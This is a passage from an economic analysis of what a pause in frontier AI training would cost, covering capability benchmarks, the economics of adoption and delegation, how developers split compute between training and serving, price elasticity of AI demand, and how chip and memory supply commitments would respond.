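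New models produced only part of the rise. For the July results, the testers added a second agent that examines the work as a demanding client would, lists its faults and sends it back. The Center for AI Safety thought this helped agents turn extra spending into better work. The testers also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, because its tokens cost more, and other models only $50. US export controls interrupted the Fable 5 test after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the rest. People could still add a second agent or pay for more attempts during a pause, so some of this progress would have happened without new models.

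METR measures how much a model can do unaided by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. Models usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR can estimate the task length at which a model would succeed half the time, called the model's **time horizon**. A horizon of five hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

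The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. Individual estimates are uncertain because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long a person would need for them. The plausible range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

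Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the common habit of reading these figures as if they applied to all office work. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took freelancers longer were not consistently harder for AI. Some of METR's newer tests depend on judgement, and models did poorly on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

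Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Their successors came out in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A model that scores 65 percent can still be useful to somebody who will finish the job, but an employer cannot leave the job to it.

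None of these measures is in units of usefulness. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale of AI capability has the equal steps of a thermometer, so nobody can read the size of an improvement directly from a graph. Doubling a model's time horizon need not double what a customer would pay. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between frontier models and models built on a small fixed budget can shrink on one measure while it grows without limit on another.

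### How the gains can be small and large at once

An improvement that saves an assisted worker little time can greatly increase what a model can do alone. If a project has 50 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 93 percent of the time completes the project correctly in about 3 percent of attempts (0.93^50 ≈ 0.03). A later model that gets each step right 98.2 percent of the time succeeds in about 40 percent.

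Now suppose an architect's assistant uses these models for the same project. She spends three hours checking the 50 steps and ten minutes correcting each mistake. On average she finds 3.5 mistakes with the first model and 0.9 with the second, so her time falls from 3 hours 35 minutes to 3 hours 9 minutes, a saving of 12 percent. The second model is about fifteen times as likely to complete the project correctly on its own, but she saves little time because most of her work is checking, which she has to do even when the model is right.

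Which gain matters more for adoption depends on what a firm wants to use AI for. The surveys of firms and workers found that most employees who use AI still do the same jobs with some help. A slightly faster assistant is unlikely to change whether their employer pays for a subscription. But for firms that want to hand over whole jobs, delegation is worthwhile only once the model succeeds often enough.

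For example, on the average Remote Labor Index project, a client can pay a freelancer $600, or first spend $150 to let an agent try and $60 to check the result. If the agent fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer. At Fable 5's success rate of 16 percent, the client would spend $210 to save an average of $97 in freelancer fees. At Fable 5.2's rate of 41 percent, the average saving would be $248. Delegation becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 35 percent, so this client would not have used agents in July but might have used them for every such project in November. The threshold for real clients will vary, because the $60 is an assumption and the $150 was a spending limit.

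A pause that began just before the threshold would therefore hurt this client far more than one that began just after it. Cheaper attempts or quicker checking could also let an existing model reach the threshold. Work that AI does unaided matters more for hardware demand than its present share of AI use suggests, because agents need so much inference.

Better models already save some assisted workers much more than 8 percent a year. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, although the models were released only about four months apart. METR counted only the hours people spent actively working, not the time agents ran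 while their users were away. The pilot covered a single task, of a kind AI is unusually good at, but it suggests that the distinction between assisted and unassisted work is becoming less clear in programming.

In other work, the latest models may add very little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes but is worth its price on difficult, complex or long tasks. Montti (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 "Feels Next Level"*, described the first Fable 5 similarly in June, with the biggest gains in programming and analysis that take sustained effort. The research firm SemiAnalysis left government and real estate out of its own test of frontier models and chose fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, explain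 that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. A pause might therefore affect estate agents much less than chip designers.

### What would improve without new models

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Guthmann (2026) asked how much economic growth and capability the world would lose to a pause over one year, five years or longer. The post appeared on 1 September 2026, eleven days before Amodei called for pacing. Guthmann imagined that frontier training had stopped and that anyone could download models as good as Fable or Astra. Several kinds of progress could continue.

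One is fine-tuning. Guthmann suggests letting each team use perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year to adapt a model. The wholesaler could train a model on its past orders until it recognised customers' abbreviations and stopped confusing two grades of steel. This would probably help most with narrow, repetitive work, where the firm has many examples and knows the right answers.

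Developers could also improve the harness around a model and its connections to other programs. The second agent in the Remote Labor Index tests is one such improvement. In the 50-step project, a checker that caught three-quarters of the mistakes and had them corrected would raise the old model's success rate on each step from 93 to about 98.2 percent, so it would do as well as the new one. A real checker might miss the same mistakes as the model it checks, and running it costs money.

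New ways of working may bring the largest gains. With the best models in Merali's experiment, a firm could have raised quality by more than a point and a half by having people leave good drafts alone, if it could tell which drafts were good. That gain required no further progress in AI. Guthmann's list also includes caching (storing work that a model would otherwise repeat) and better use of data centres, which would both lower the cost of running existing models.

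In the first year or two, developers and firms would have plenty of these improvements left to try, especially with models released just before the pause. The returns would shrink as the capability overhang ran out.

### What a two-year pause would cost

Merali used the 8 percent and a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu to project AI's effect on American productivity over a decade. The method multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent) by labour's share of costs (57 percent) and by the gain on each task. Merali started with the 81 percent gain from having AI at all and added five years of progress, to represent the middle of the decade. This gave a gain of 175 percent per task and a projected rise in productivity of about 20 percent.

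That result is too high, because the method requires the share of labour costs that AI saves, which cannot exceed 100 percent. When a worker becomes 2.75 times as productive, the labour cost of a task falls by 64 percent. With this correction, the projection falls from 20 to about 7 percent. If models never improved beyond those in the experiment, the gain would still be about 5 percent, and a two-year pause followed by normal progress would give about 6.5 percent. These figures all assume that firms use AI wherever it can help, however good the models are.

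A simpler calculation can include changes in adoption. It is only illustrative, and its growth rates are assumptions. Suppose that

value of AI = amount of use × value per use

and that both start at 1. If neither changes for two years, the total value is 2. If value per use instead grows steadily by a factor *G* each year, the total over *T* years is

(*G*^*T* − 1) / ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm. An 8 percent time saving lets people do the same work in 92 percent of the time, so each hour produces 1/0.92, or 1.087, times as much. With *G* = 1.087 the two-year total is 2.18, and a pause that held it at 2 would lose about 8 percent of the value. If value per use would have doubled every year, the total would have been 4.33 and the pause would lose about 54 percent. Doubling represents a world in which firms can hand over many more whole jobs each year. It is much slower than the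 growth in time horizons, but a longer horizon is not worth proportionally more.

The calculation so far assumes that the amount of use stays constant. Now suppose that without a pause, use would grow by 50 percent a year, a little more slowly than the share of American employees who use AI daily has been growing. A pause might leave this growth unchanged, slow it because models never cross the next threshold, or speed it up because firms stop waiting for better models. The table shows how each case would affect the total value over two years.

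| Growth in use | Value per use would have grown 8.7% a year | Value per use would have doubled each year |
|---|---|---|
| None, with or without a pause | 8% lost | 54% lost |
| 50% a year, with or without a pause | 9% lost | 58% lost |
| 50% a year normally, 25% in a pause | 26% lost | 65% lost |
| 50% a year normally, 75% in a pause | 9% gained | 49% lost |

When better models add little to each use, the loss from a pause depends mainly on adoption, and adoption growth of 63 percent a year instead of 50 would cancel it. When better models add a lot, use would have to triple every year to make up for their absence, which is hard to imagine. The last row seems the least likely, because little evidence so far suggests that firms are waiting for better models. The second row is probably the closest for chatbots and similar help. The third is more plausible for agents, because they can do more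 jobs with each improvement.

The table is too pessimistic in assuming that value per use would not rise at all during a pause. If better harnesses, fine-tuning and experience raised it by 41 percent a year, when new models would have doubled it, the loss would fall from 54 percent to a third, with use unchanged. In the slower case, the loss would fall from 8 to about 5 percent if a pause limited only training compute and Merali's estimate for algorithms is right.

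The loss would also continue after the pause ended. After two years without improvement, value per use would be 15 percent lower than it would have been without the pause in the slow case, and 75 percent lower in the fast case. If progress then resumed at its old rate, users would stay two years behind. They would catch up sooner if researchers had spent the pause developing methods to apply as soon as training restarted.

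## Whether serving existing models would use the computing power freed from training

A frontier pause would deprive users of some improvements, but it would also free chips that developers had meant to use for training. Developers could use those chips to serve customers almost immediately. Whether customers would use all the freed computing power depends on how much there is, whether they are short of computing power now, and how much more they would buy if it became cheaper.

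### How developers divide their computing power

The most useful figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its planned sale of shares. In the first half of the year, Anthropic had $8.945 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses and $16.286 billion in revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this expense was for research and development, and less than a third was for serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

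Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*, put Anthropic's cost of supplying customers at $2.4 billion. If all of that paid for computing power, serving models made up 27 percent of the company's computing bill. Herrera and Kahn also report that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research, but that is more than its entire computing bill, so the figure probably includes other costs, such as salaries.

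Figures for other developers are older. Epoch AI compiled a breakdown for Anthropic in 2025 from press reports of the company's projections, and took figures for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents they published when listing their shares. It also used press reports to estimate how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024.

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving | Serving as a share of the two (%) |
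|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $2 billion | about 30 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than half of $8.945 billion | about $2.4 billion | 27 to 33 |

Z.ai had revenue of only $27 million in the half-year covered, so it had little customer use to serve. Anthropic's serving share seems to have fallen while its revenue grew enormously, although one would expect the share to rise as a developer gains customers. The fall may not be real, because the two estimates come from different kinds of accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article by capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's reported costs for 2025 at $34 billion, close to half of it paid to Microsoft, its largest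 supplier of computing power. That total is more recent than OpenAI's other figures but of little help here, because it does not separate research from serving.

In all these figures, research includes both experiments and the final training runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI estimated that final runs of released models took only a minority of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and that experiments and unreleased models took the rest. Final runs probably took a larger share at Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI researchers Sevilla and Edelman said in a 2025 podcast that xAI had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips, at a site that then had 100,000 to 200,000. But a final run lasts only a few months, and the chips then go back to other work.

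A ban on training above the frontier would therefore free fewer chips than the table suggests, since most experiments could continue. Pacing, which lets training continue, would free even fewer. Only a ban that also covered research into cheaper models would free most of the research share.

Safety research would also need some of the computing power freed from training. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used an estimated 6 percent of the company's research computing in a single week. That is about 4 percent of all the computing Anthropic runs. Safety researchers would presumably ask for more during a pause meant to let their work catch up.

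A pause could also reduce demand for inference, because AI researchers use AI heavily and would use less of it if a law stopped their research. In one week, research driven by AI itself used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research computing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month.

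A pause would free a smaller share of the world's AI computing power than of a leading developer's. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. Much of it is used to recommend videos, choose advertisements or serve other companies' models. If the frontier developers use at most half of the world's AI computing power and devote 70 percent of that to research, even the strictest ban would free no more than 35 percent of the world's total.

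### Whether customers are short of computing power

Anthropic has been paying a premium for short-term computing power, which suggests that spare capacity is scarce. Its computing bill rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows* (2026). About half of the third-quarter bill, $5.0 billion, was for computing power bought under short-term commitments. This "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing power under multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Anthropic's revenue for each dollar of computing fell from just over $2 to $1.72.

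Such a premium suggests that few chips were idle, but Anthropic was short of computing power for all its work, including research. If research took 70 percent of the third-quarter bill, it cost about $6.9 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its short-term computing. If a pause had stopped that research, Anthropic could have dropped every short-term contract and still had more than enough computing power for its customers. The premium would then have shrunk or disappeared, because the companies that rent out chips at short notice would have lost one of their largest buyers.

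Such savings are one reason a slowdown might suit developers. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, notes that they have to keep paying for new rounds of research while also securing capacity for their customers. A coordinated slowdown could relieve that strain, though Hsiao found no public evidence that this was the reason for the September calls for one.

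One large transfer of chips between developers has already happened. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion worth of computing power through 2029 from Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Parekh links the first of these deals to Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis. In the podcast, Sevilla thought xAI had used the Memphis site almost entirely to train Grok. So when one developer had spare chips, a rival with fast-growing sales rented them within a year or so. This is a good precedent for a pause at a single company, but in a general pause every developer would have spare chips at once.

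Limits on use are weaker evidence of a shortage than they appear. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described such limits in April and concluded that the industry was not buying enough computing power to meet full demand. But many of the people who reach a limit pay a fixed monthly fee. Another hour of an agent's work costs them nothing, so they want more of it than they would pay for. Demand from businesses that pay by the token is better evidence. These businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, and the company's total revenue rose by another 47 percent in the third quarter.

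Supply has been growing quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is higher because it accounts for memory and the connections between chips, which matter a lot when a model produces long passages of text, and newer chips are much better at both. Older training chips would therefore be less useful for serving agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. Even so, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand for AI chips as greater than supply in November, as the hyperscalers had in March.

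But some customers already think they are spending too much. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, which found that after companies had invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman called corporate worry about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far. These companies are not waiting for more capacity at today's prices, though they might use more if prices fell.

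### When cheaper AI raises total spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many more uses for them. People who expect the same of AI argue that each fall in its price will increase customers' total spending on it. Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

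Economists measure the response by price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity people buy for each one percent change in price. It is normally negative, so call its size *ε*. If *ε* stays the same at every price *p*, then

use = *A* × *p*^(−*ε*)

spending = *p* × use = *A* × *p*^(1 − *ε*)

where *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, including how good the models are. When *ε* is greater than one, a lower price raises spending. When it is less than one, a lower price reduces spending, although people use more. At exactly one, spending stays the same, as it would for a firm with a fixed AI budget that always spends all of it.

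An insurer that uses AI to read 1,000 letters a day will not receive more letters because AI gets cheaper. If the price halves, its bill halves too, so its price elasticity of demand is close to zero. A software company might respond to the same price cut by having agents search its code for security flaws three times as often. Its bill would then rise by 50 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.6. Total demand for AI combines both kinds, and much of the current spending is on programming, where customers can usually find another test to run.

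The effect of a lower price on chip demand also depends on why the price fell. If a developer halves its price because it has found a way to do each job with half as many chips, it needs more chips only if customers buy more than twice as many jobs, so the threshold is again an elasticity of one. If it halves its price by accepting a smaller profit, each job needs as many chips as before, so any extra job increases chip demand.

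At the start of a pause, a developer would be more likely to leave chips idle because filling them would reduce its profit. Anthropic must pay its suppliers much of what it has promised them whether or not it uses the computing power, so serving another customer on an idle chip would cost it little. The table shows how far the price would have to fall for customers to use all the chips immediately, and what would happen to revenue, if a developer used 30 percent of its chips for serving and the pause freed the rest.

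| Price elasticity (size) | New price, % of old | New revenue, % of old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 30 |
| 1 | 30 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 45 | 149 |
| 2 | 55 | 183 |

Anthropic could cut its prices substantially, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent supplying customers. If the price elasticity of demand were one, it could put all its chips to use by charging 30 percent of the old price, and its revenue would not change. If the elasticity were 0.5, cutting prices enough to use all the chips would reduce its revenue from $16.3 billion to $4.9 billion, well below its computing bill. It would do better to leave some chips idle, although competition from other developers with idle chips might force its prices down anyway.

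### What past price falls can show

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). Some costs have fallen much faster. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test, at a standard of 75 percent correct, went from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold fall. An earlier Epoch AI summary gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

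If only the price changed, a 13-fold fall would multiply spending by 1.7 with an elasticity of 1.2, and cut it by 40 percent with an elasticity of 0.8. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 2.35 times as much on serving customers as it had a year earlier. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You 2026) estimates that the company's total computing bill, including research, has been growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. If the 13-fold fall is taken as the change in price and the 2.35-fold rise as the change in spending, the elasticity is about 1.3, which would support Jevons.

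But *A* changed as well. Models improved, agents became useful and people learned to work with them, all of which would have increased demand at any given price. If the elasticity were only 0.8, these changes would have had to raise demand about fourfold in a year to produce the same growth in spending, which is quite possible given how much the models improved. Anthropic's figure could also reflect customers it won from competitors.

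Most customers moved to better models at similar prices, so they did not pay 13 times less. The price drop mainly benefited people who still wanted only the old abilities. Drawing on Anthropic's filing, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so greater use must have added about $6 billion. Prices were about 3.4 percent lower than they would have been without the cuts, and use, measured at the old prices, was 52 percent higher. If the price cuts had caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 12, which is far too high to be plausible, so nearly all of the growth came from something else.

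Axios called the combination of cheaper computing and rising total spending a "classic Jevons Paradox". Spending could be rising because lower prices lead people to use much more computing, as Jevons would predict, or because better models are responsible for most of the growth. A pause would separate the two explanations because models would stop improving. Before then, a large price cut on an unchanged model would be a fairer test. Anthropic's 20 percent cut to the price of Fable in November doesn't isolate the effect of price, because the company released a better version on the same day.

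### Costs and demand during a pause

Costs would probably keep falling quickly under pacing. Under a ban on training above the frontier, the decline might slow after a year or two, once developers had distilled the best existing models and had no better ones to distil. A ban that also covered cheaper models would slow it immediately. Making new chips inference-only would slow it more gradually, since developers could still train on older chips.

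The effect of slower cost declines on chip demand also depends on the price elasticity of demand for AI. Suppose a strict ban reduced the yearly saving from 13-fold to twofold, and that all of the saving came from using fewer chips per job. With an elasticity of 1.5, demand for chips would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would shrink by 13 percent a year instead of 40 percent. A ban on efficiency research would therefore hurt chip sellers if elasticity is above 1, as Jevons's argument requires, and help them if it is below 1.

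The other uncertainty is how much demand would grow without better models. Thompson dates the current strong demand for computing power to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but his own software projects since then suggest that users keep finding new uses for existing models.

Anthropic's customers behave the same way on a larger scale. Rijo puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Some of them were extending AI to more staff and more tasks, which they could have done with the old models. Others were buying agents that had hardly worked a year before. We can't tell from the retention figure how much of the growth came from each kind of spending.

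Revenue also grows much faster than the need for chips. Anthropic's first-half revenue was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but its spending on supplying customers was only 2.35 times as high. It earned about $1.14 for each dollar of this spending in early 2025 and $6.80 in early 2026. Since a dollar buys more computing power each year, Anthropic's use of computing power must have grown somewhat more than 2.35-fold, but probably far less than 14-fold. Forecasts based on the growth of AI sales can therefore overstate how quickly serving customers would use the freed chips.

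### How long the slack would last

Suppose total capacity is fixed and a pause frees a share *s* of it. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, serves customers, whose needs grow by a factor *G* each year. After *t* years they need (1 − *s*) × *G*^*t*. The slack ends when this reaches 1, the whole capacity, which happens after

*t* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *G*

years. If the pause frees half the chips and needs double every year, serving fills them in one year. If needs grow by 30 percent a year, it takes about 2.6 years. The table gives the time in years for other values.

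| Share freed | Needs grow 1.3-fold a year | Needs double each year | Needs grow fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |

*G* is the factor by which customers' need for computing power grows, after accounting for efficiency gains. If customers ask for three times as much work and better software halves the computing power each job needs, *G* is 1.5.

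Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate for a leading developer under the strictest ban. If the ban freed 70 percent of its chips and the computing power needed for serving grew 2.35-fold a year, serving would use all the freed chips in about 17 months. If safety research took three times its present share, that would fall to about 15 months. If half the research were still legal, as it might be under a ban only on training above the frontier, serving would use the remaining freed chips in about 11 months.

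These estimates are probably too short, because the 2.35-fold annual growth occurred while models were improving. If better models caused half of that growth, meaning *G* would have been 1.53 without them, the 17 months would become nearly three years, longer than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. Developers could fill the chips sooner by cutting prices, but their revenue would fall unless demand was elastic.

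The freed chips would sit idle for less time if they were spread across all owners of AI chips. If a pause freed 35 percent of the world's AI computing power and the computing power needed for serving doubled every year, serving would use all of the freed capacity in about seven months. But frontier developers would hold nearly all the idle chips, so they would have to find customers among companies that now use their own chips or rent them elsewhere.

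In practice, capacity would grow during a pause, because companies have already ordered chips for delivery well into it. If capacity grows by a factor *H* each year, the slack lasts ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(*G*/*H*) years, provided *G* is greater than *H*. If half the chips are free and needs double every year, the slack lasts one year with fixed capacity and 2.4 years if capacity grows 50 percent a year. If capacity also doubles every year, the slack never ends.

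## Orders for chips and memory

If a pause began in January 2027, companies would already have ordered many of the chips due over the following two years. Someone would have to pay for those chips even if developers could serve all their new customers with computing power freed from research. Who would pay, and how large the drop in later orders would be, depends on a long chain of suppliers.

### From an order to a working chip

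When Microsoft wants more computing power to rent out, it can order chips from Nvidia, which designs them but has no factories of its own. Google also uses its own chips, which it develops with Broadcom. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for both Nvidia and Google on silicon discs called wafers, which takes three months or more. Meanwhile, SK Hynix or Samsung in South Korea, or Micron in the United States, makes the high-bandwidth memory, a stack of thin memory chips that sits beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory on a substrate, a small board that carries power and signals. Companies such as Foxconn then build the packages into servers.

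A missing part at any stage holds up the finished server, so Nvidia reserves capacity along the whole supply chain. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would expand its production for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. The new lines should start in the second half of 2027, but full capacity is not due until the third quarter of 2028. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also committed billions of dollars to packaging, optical parts and chip testing, with the extra supply arriving in 2027 and 2028.

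Memory takes about as long. Jim Handy, who runs the chip research firm Objective Analysis, says in *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026) that producers' output today depends on how much demand they forecast two years ago. Those forecasts were too low, which caused the present shortage. The buildings that will house the chips have to be planned even further ahead. SiliconANGLE quotes Jensen Huang as saying that land, power and the building's shell are "often two to three years out". A six-month pause could therefore begin and end before a factory planned today had produced anything.

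### Who pays for an order nobody needs

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have grown much faster than its sales. The October 2025 figure below comes from a copy of a company filing on Boardroom Alpha. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives the figures for April and July 2026. The latest figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of another filing.

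| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ billion) | Supply commitments ($ billion) | Commitments as a multiple of quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 50.3 | 0.9 |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 119 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 279 | 2.9 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 390 | 3.4 |

The July jump in Nvidia's supply commitments was mainly for memory. Jeong (2026), in *Nvidia's Supply Commitments Reach 386 Trillion Won* (in Korean), names Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as the main suppliers under these long-term contracts. Part of the increase must reflect longer contracts and the steep rise in memory prices, so it is a poor guide to how many more chips Nvidia expects to sell.

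Of the $279 billion, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year and $88 billion the year after. A two-year pause starting in January 2027 would coincide with $175 billion of purchases that Nvidia had agreed to by July, plus much of what it has added since.

A chip designer that cancels an order usually has to pay at least for the work already done. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the market it was designed for. Demand shrank, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could not sell and purchases it had committed to. The loss was small for Nvidia, but it involved only one product in one country.

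Memory makers have tried to pass more of the risk to their customers. Park (2026), in *AI CEOs Call for a "Slower Pace" but Chipmakers Hear "Send Us More"* (in Korean), reports that Samsung plans to sell 60 to 70 percent of its memory output under long-term contracts and has signed them with the five largest data-centre customers. SK Hynix has signed about ten such contracts. Micron has 16, and 14 of these guarantee it about $100 billion in total revenue, with contracts running to 2030. Guaranteed revenue protects Micron better than a guaranteed sales quantity, which would bring in much less if market prices fell sharply.

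Nvidia has taken on some of its customers' risk. According to Fortune (2026), it guarantees to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity for some smaller cloud companies, which reassures their lenders. In return, it gets part of the rent above that minimum. If a pause left such a data centre half empty, Nvidia might have to pay to use chips it had already sold. It has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of obligations at a site in Ohio that OpenAI will lease, with the guarantee taking effect in stages.

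| Commitment | Size | Who bears the cost if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchases from suppliers | $390 billion (October 2026) | Nvidia, unless suppliers agree to new terms |
| Minimum sales under Micron's contracts | About $100 billion, to 2030 | Micron's customers |
| Nvidia's agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion (July 2026) | Nvidia |
| Nvidia's guarantees of customers' sites | Up to $108.5 billion (August 2026) | Nvidia, if the customers default |

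*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. A sudden fall in demand would therefore hurt Nvidia first. Its suppliers would suffer later, when contracts ended or a struggling customer asked for easier terms. A memory maker might well agree to them, since it will want to sell to the same few customers for many years.

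### Why orders swing more than use

Companies buy chips to add to their stock or to replace old ones. Orders therefore depend mostly on how fast the stock they need is growing, and only a little on its size. Economists call this the accelerator effect.

Suppose cloud companies own 100 chips, need 200 next year and must replace 20 old ones. They buy 120. If they need only 150, they buy 70, with 50 to expand and 20 to replace old ones. Their orders are then 42 percent lower, even though they are using 50 percent more chips than the year before. If they still need only 100, they buy just the 20 replacements.

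Orders can fall short of plans and still exceed last year's. In this example, the companies had doubled their stock from 50 to 100 chips the year before, so they had bought 50 chips to expand and, at the same replacement rate, 10 to replace old ones. Orders therefore rise from 60 to 70, but the suppliers had built factories to produce 120.

During a pause, chips freed from research can also meet new demand before anyone needs to buy more. The table continues the example with two pauses, one that frees 35 percent of the chips, which is the upper limit estimated earlier for the strictest worldwide ban, and one that frees half. It assumes that the number of chips needed for everything except the stopped research doubles each year, and that owners use every freed chip before ordering another.

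| Chips ordered | No pause | Pause frees 35% | Pause frees 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before the pause | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First year | 120 | 50 | 20 |
| Second year | 240 | 156 | 120 |

In the middle column, first-year orders fall slightly below those of the previous year and then triple, though chipmakers would still sell far less than they had planned. If the need for chips grew by 30 percent a year instead of doubling, the freed chips would last about a year and eight months, and orders would stay close to the replacement level for most of that time.

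Actual growth has so far been faster than in this example. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so growth has already slowed considerably without a fall in sales. Nvidia reported that its data-centre revenue rose by 110 percent in the year to October 2026.

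The stock of AI computing power has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, or by 160 percent. At that rate, a stock of 100 units would include about 62 bought in the past year, ignoring replacements. Purchases over the next year would fall below that level only if the needed stock grew by less than about 62 percent. The rough estimate in the last section is that Anthropic's need for computing power to serve customers might grow by 53 percent a year without better models. If the whole market's needs grew at that rate, orders would fall by about 14 percent, and by more once chips freed by the pause came into use.

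Double ordering can make the fall worse. During a shortage, a cloud company that needs 1,000 chips may order 2,000 because it expects to receive only half of what it orders. When the shortage ends, it cancels the extra 1,000, even though it needs as many chips as before. By then, its supplier may have ordered parts or built a factory for all 2,000.

Inventories have a similar effect. Suppose a server maker keeps enough parts in its warehouse for one quarter's sales. When sales rise from 100 to 120, it must buy 120 for customers and another 20 for the warehouse, 140 in all. If sales then return to 100, it can take 20 from the warehouse and buy only 80. Its sales have fallen by 17 percent and its orders by 43 percent. The same thing can happen at each stage of the supply chain, so the company furthest from the customer may see the largest swing in orders, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

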